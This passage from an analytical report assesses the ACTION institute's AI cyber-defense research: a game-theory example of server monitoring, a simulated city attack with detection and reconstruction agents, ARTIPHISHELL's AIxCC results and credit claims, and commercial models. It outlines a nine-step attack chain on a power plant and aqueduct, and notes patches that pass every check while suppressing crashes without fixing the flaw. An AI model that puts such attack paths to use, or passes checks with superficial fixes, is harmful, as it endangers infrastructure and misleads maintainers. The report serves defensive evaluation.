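The attacker will choose the server with the larger expected gain, so the defender does best by making the two gains equal. Setting 10(1 − *p*) = 5*p* gives *p* = 2/3 and an expected gain of 10/3, or about 3.3, from either server.

| Time spent watching A | Gain from attacking A | Gain from attacking B | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
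| Half | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Never | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A defender who always watches the same server loses at least 5. Splitting the time evenly is no better than always watching A. The two-thirds rule works even if the attacker knows it, as long as the attacker can't predict which server the defender is watching at a given moment. ACTION's researchers want this kind of guarantee for much more complicated networks.

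The guarantee depends on the defender knowing what each server is worth to the attacker. If B is really worth 10, an attacker who targets B can expect to gain 6.7, twice the supposed limit. Real attacks also take many steps, and each side learns about the other along the way. Another reason to model the opponent, according to Hespanha, is that a protection against one type of attack can make another possible.

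### One attack through all four tasks

The institute's grant proposal included a fictional city, New Esperanza, whose power plant and aqueduct come under attack from a hostile state. The researchers have since built a simulated version, the Globally Accessible Test Environment (GATE), on Amazon's cloud service. It has a "smart city" of Linux computers, a power plant in which two feed supplies enter a heat-producing reactor, and a water treatment works. A poster by Yeke, Yu and colleagues, in *GATE*, sets out an attack in nine steps:

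1. The attacker sets up a phishing website.
2. A victim downloads and runs a malicious program from it.
3. The attacker steals plans of the industrial control systems.
4. The attacker moves through the network to the power plant's operator screen.
5. The attacker changes the settings of the controllers that run the plant.
6. The plant explodes.
7. The attacker moves on to the aqueduct.
8. The attacker sends a false command to its equipment.
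9. A water tank overflows.

Vulnerability assessment should begin before an attack. ACTION wants agents to consider how the parts of a system depend on one another, because a weakness that looks harmless can be serious if it gives an attacker a path to a critical part. In GATE, an agent would need to find that someone who controls an ordinary city computer can reach the power plant's operator screen. Closing that route would stop the attack at step 4, even if somebody fell for the phishing site.

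For detection, GATE has an agent called SAIN, which monitors the values inside the plant's controllers and enforces a narrow permitted range for each, based on what the plant is doing. A wide-open valve might be normal while a tank is filling but dangerous during a reaction. A fixed range would have to allow both, so an attacker could do damage while staying within it. *Globally Accessible Test Environment (GATE) Attacks and Defense Agents*, by Yeke, Ozmen and colleagues, reports a test in which SAIN detected and countered the attack on the plant.

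SAIN monitors only the industrial controllers, so it has nothing to detect until step 5. By then the attacker has stolen the plans and crossed the network. Catching the earlier steps would require other detectors, such as ones that examine files or network traffic, and the GATE team plans to add agents for both.

After raising the alarm, SAIN notified a second agent, ATLAS, which used records of computer activity to reconstruct the attacker's steps. This is a start on attribution, but it doesn't establish who the attacker was. An attribution agent would have to compare the phishing site, the malicious program and the attacker's methods with those of known groups, and allow for attackers who copy each other's tools or work together. Yeke and colleagues did not report testing such an agent.

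Defenders would use ATLAS's account to respond and recover. Countering the change at step 5 protects the plant but leaves the attacker inside the network, free to try the aqueduct. Defenders would still need to disconnect the victim's computer, shut off the attacker's access and check every controller for altered settings. ACTION also wants agents to learn from each incident so that the same route doesn't work again.

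This last task creates a tension between speed and human oversight. Vigna told KCBX that defense needs automation because "humans are not fast enough", but in UCSB Computer Science's *New ACTION Institute Teams Humans and AI to Fight Cyberattacks* he called for keeping a person involved in decisions. If a reactor is about to explode, there is little time for a person to approve a response. One reasonable division would let an agent immediately hold the controllers within safe limits and leave a human operator to decide on anything more disruptive, such as shutting down the plant. The GATE team has not yet shown how it would divide these decisions, though it also plans to add an agent for working with people.

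The test shows that two separately built agents can pass work to each other, which is the sort of result a center should produce. It is much weaker evidence of how well they would defend a real city. The researchers wrote the attack themselves and reported no false-alarm rate, though a false alarm could disrupt a power plant. Their attack is also easier to spot than the one in the proposal, where the intruders slipped a flawed component into open-source software the city used and logged in with credentials bought on underground forums.

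## What has ACTION produced, and how much is due to NSF?

ARTIPHISHELL is the most prominent system that ACTION presents as a product of its research. It is a cyber reasoning system, meaning software that finds and repairs flaws in programs without human help. The team Shellphish built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Seven of 42 teams reached the 2025 final, where their systems ran unaided for about 143 hours on well-known open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws.

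### How ARTIPHISHELL works

UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025) describes more than sixty AI agents that work together. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of all seven finalists' code, count 53 components, some of which don't use a language model at all. The two sources probably just divide the system up differently. Most of the people who wrote the study had competed in AIxCC, chiefly for the winning team, so its judgments of rivals call for a little caution. By its account, ARTIPHISHELL works roughly like this:

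1. **Search.** Conventional tools called fuzzers run the program on huge numbers of inputs and watch for crashes. Language models help by writing grammars, which are rules for producing valid inputs such as web addresses or database queries.
2. **Rank the suspects.** Other tools examine the code without running it. They and the language models vote on which places look most dangerous.
3. **Confirm.** One agent looks for an input that reaches the suspicious code, and another turns it into an input that triggers the flaw. Failed attempts go back to the fuzzers as starting points.
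4. **Diagnose.** The system compares several triggering inputs, crash records and other evidence to find the underlying cause.
5. **Patch.** One agent searches the code freely and writes a repair. A second patcher makes a single minimal change, guided by program analysis.
6. **Test.** The system rebuilds the program, reruns the triggering inputs and the project's own tests, asks a language model whether the repair is superficial, and fuzzes the repaired program for five minutes.
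7. **Submit.** It picks the smallest set of patches that covers every confirmed flaw.

The design uses language models cautiously. Before the results came out, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) placed Shellphish among the teams that used these models to improve conventional tools, and reported that the team never submitted a patch without first confirming the flaw.

### How it did in the final

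ARTIPHISHELL came fifth of seven. The winner was Atlantis, built by a team from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities called Team Atlanta. The scores below come from Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, and the spending figures come from Trail of Bits (2025), which finished second.

| | Shellphish | Team Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Total points | 135.89 | 392.76 |
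| Finding flaws | 47.94 | 79.71 |
| Repairing flaws | 54.31 | 171.10 |
| Judging bug reports | 8.47 | 5.99 |
| Linking related findings | 25.29 | 136.38 |
| Correct submissions | 94.83% | 91.27% |
| Spent on language models | $2,900 | $29,400 |
| Spent on computing | $54,900 | $73,900 |

Shellphish had the highest share of correct submissions of any team, but the scoring rule gave it almost no benefit for this. According to Team Atlanta, the organizers multiplied a team's points by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were correct. A team would keep practically all its points if 95% of its submissions were correct, and 94% of them if only half were. A volunteer maintaining open-source software would care much more about the difference, because every bad patch takes time to review.

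Shellphish fell furthest behind on repairs. *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 flaws found by Shellphish and 43 by Team Atlanta. A correct patch earned three to six points, so Shellphish's repair score implies 10 to 18 patches.

Engineering faults caused part of the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues report that Shellphish later described several, including a wrongly set budget for language models. The team spent only about 6% of the $50,000 it had for them, which fits that explanation. Its score is therefore a poor measure of what the design could do without these faults.

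### What the joint figures measure

The ACTION Institute announced the result with combined figures for all seven finalists and didn't give Shellphish's rank. Most of these figures need correcting or explaining.

- **77% of planted flaws found.** At least one team found each of 54 flaws, out of what the organizers first thought were 70. In a correction to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the agency reduced the total to 63, which raises the share to 86%. The teams patched 43 of the 63, or 68%.
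- **18 previously unknown real flaws.** This was DARPA's count in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects, of which the teams had patched 12. Every team found at least one, and six of DARPA's 18 were Team Atlanta's.
- **45 minutes per patch.** This is the average across the finalists. ARTIPHISHELL deliberately held its patches for at least an hour while it looked for the smallest set, so its own average was presumably longer.
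- **About $152.** The institute presented this as the average cost of identifying and patching a flaw. Carney's slides define it as the cost of one successful task, which could be a triggering input, a patch, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking such findings.

Shellphish's own costs were much higher than $152 per flaw. It spent $57,800 and found 28 flaws, about $2,060 each. It produced at most 18 patches, so each repaired flaw cost at least $3,200. That may still be good value, since DARPA notes that companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars per reported flaw.

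### Is ARTIPHISHELL ACTION's work?

Giovanni Vigna, who directs ACTION and advises Shellphish, called ARTIPHISHELL "a direct application" of the institute's research. He and Christopher Kruegel, another ACTION leader, guided the team, and many of its members came from UC Santa Barbara and Purdue, which both belong to ACTION. The system also fits the institute's agenda, which includes vulnerability assessment and cooperation among agents.

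The evidence that ACTION's research shaped the system is much weaker. Shellphish dates from 2005 and came third in a 2016 DARPA contest for automated hacking systems. ACTION's award began in June 2023, only two months before DARPA announced AIxCC. In Purdue University's *Shellphish qualifies for AIxCC Final event with $2-million cash award* (2024), team member Antonio Bianchi traced many of the ideas behind ARTIPHISHELL to four other DARPA programs. Neither that article nor UC Santa Barbara's announcement of the final entry mentions ACTION.

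Arizona State University, the third main partner, isn't a member of ACTION. Three of its professors organize the Shellphish Support Syndicate, the small business behind the entry, according to ASU News' *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024).

DARPA and AI companies supplied most of the support that can be traced:

- DARPA and ARPA-H awarded the team $2 million for reaching the final. That is more than Georgia Tech's entire five-year share of ACTION.
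- Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for using their models during development.
- Finalists also received $100,000 in cloud computing for development, and up to $135,000 in computing and model credits for the final itself.

UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens* reports that the university's security lab processed more than 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, through OpenAI's models during the two years of development.

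ACTION may well have paid some of the students and professors while they worked on ARTIPHISHELL, but its announcement doesn't include an amount. NSF may also deserve some credit for funding Vigna and Kruegel's research on flaw-finding software before ACTION existed. On the available evidence, ARTIPHISHELL is a Shellphish project, financed largely by DARPA, that shares people and goals with ACTION. Its code is public, so the institute could strengthen its claim by identifying which parts came from its own research.

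The institute also claimed that the system's design ensured "mathematically sound" patches. Nothing in the published account of ARTIPHISHELL supports this. The system checks patches by testing them, and a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Team Atlanta gives the example of wrapping a Java program's main entry point in code that catches every error, which stops the crash but leaves the flaw. Zhang and colleagues found that all of Shellphish's patches were correct, but they attribute this mainly to strict filtering and to which flaws the team happened to patch. A mathematical guarantee would require a proof about how the repaired program behaves, and they don't describe one.

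### Team Atlanta's win

ACTION has a weaker connection to the winning team. The ACTION Institute's *AIxCC Finalists* notes that Team Atlanta is based at Georgia Tech, an ACTION member, and included several doctoral students of Wenke Lee, a professor there. It doesn't claim that ACTION's research went into Atlantis.

Kim and colleagues thank Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH for making the work possible, but don't mention NSF or ACTION. Zhang and colleagues, whose study also covers ARTIPHISHELL, credit ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta. NSF may have supported some of the same students at other times, as it does at most large American computer science departments, but that would be a very weak reason to credit NSF with the win.

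### Work that names the award

AIxCC tested only the ability to find and fix flaws in source code. Evidence on ACTION's other three tasks (detection, attribution, and response and recovery) has to come from papers that acknowledge the institute's award, IIS-2229876.

The most informative work is the Illinois study of network alerts, which bears directly on how to test a detector. But ACTION's grant was only one of nine NSF grants that funded the study, so the institute can claim only part of the credit.

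*A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a more recent example, examines the use of AI to produce and share threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods. The researchers surveyed practitioners and ran their own evaluation using a dataset. The work is close to ACTION's aims because the graph-building tools and attribution agents that other NSF-funded researchers want to build depend on good threat intelligence. A separate award from the Office of Naval Research also supported the work. As with the Illinois study, the acknowledgment shows that ACTION helped pay for the research but not how much it contributed.

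ACTION also supports student research. In summer 2026, a University of Washington student joined a Georgia Tech laboratory to design a way to check whether a threat detector will still work on a different network or on newer data, a problem closely related to concept drift. Three undergraduates, partly funded by ACTION, spent eight weeks at Rutgers working on the theory of how groups of agents learn from one another. Both projects fit the research plan well, but they are small, and the institute's notices describe the students' work without reporting how well any resulting tool performed.

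In the same notices, the institute promotes two "ACTION benchmarks", JobBench and Agents' Last Exam, which Meta and OpenAI both cited when they launched new models on the same day. A Washington doctoral student, working with an ACTION professor and two ACTION undergraduates, helped build the benchmarks, which is a smaller role than the headline suggests. The institute describes both as AI evaluation benchmarks and does not connect them to security, so their use by Meta and OpenAI suggests influence on AI testing in general, not on cyber defense.

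ACTION's researchers have also organized the institute's first workshop on AI agents in offensive and defensive cyber operations, part of a computer security conference in Los Angeles in December 2026. The workshop could help set research priorities, but it is too early to judge its results.

### Have commercial models overtaken this work?

Even if ACTION deserves full credit for ARTIPHISHELL, a skeptic could ask whether universities should build such systems now that general-purpose commercial models can find and repair flaws.

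The case was already fairly strong in 2025. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the same 63 planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. With three attempts at each flaw, it correctly repaired 33, for a total of about $120 in model fees. They concluded that a system reliably combining ordinary fuzzing with a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three, ahead of ARTIPHISHELL.

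The comparison is unfair to the finalists in one respect, because Claude Code started with a confirmed flaw and worked in a controlled laboratory setting, while the finalists had to find the flaws themselves and keep a large system running for six days. But most of the extra difficulty was in engineering, which makes such systems harder to justify as research.

All the finalists also depended on commercial models. Anthropic and OpenAI received about 94% of what the teams spent on language models in the final. ARTIPHISHELL's three most-used models were OpenAI's o4-mini and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Newer models can presumably do much of what ARTIPHISHELL's specialized agents were built to do.

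In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump matters a great deal for attack and defense generally, but it is less direct evidence about ARTIPHISHELL, which was built to find and repair flaws.

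Defenders of university research can reply that repair, evaluation and open tools still need work. There is good evidence that repair remains a problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a fix.

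Better patch-writing software may not close that gap. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to read each report, decide whether it matters, check the proposed repair and release a new version. If their time is the main constraint, they most need patches they can trust and fewer bad reports. In that case, ARTIPHISHELL's accuracy would be more useful to them than it was in the contest.

The case for NSF's contribution is clearest in evaluation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, and 20 of them were wrong. Some suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, and one agent's patch for an image library produced the wrong colors at the edges. Finding such errors took expert review, about one person-week for each of the two patching agents they tested. Companies have less reason to publish such results about their own products.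 *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that repair flaws, continues this work. Stronger models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but independent researchers will still need to measure how many.

The record on open tools is encouraging, though it isn't specific to universities. All seven finalists agreed to release their systems, according to AIxCC's *Open Source Archive*, and three of the teams, including those in second and third place, came from companies. The contest versions are hard to reuse because they need large cloud installations and cost hundreds of dollars per program examined. Georgia Tech researchers have since built OSS-CRS, an open framework meant to make such systems easier to run. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, reports that Team Atlanta used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects. Maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more, which were being repaired.

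That is a useful result from a university group, but again there is little sign that NSF funded it. Team Atlanta gave $2 million of its prize to the Georgia Tech laboratory that continues the work, and OpenAI added a donation and model credits. ACTION's announcement describes plans for a startup to sell ARTIPHISHELL's technology but gives no count of flaws repaired since the contest.
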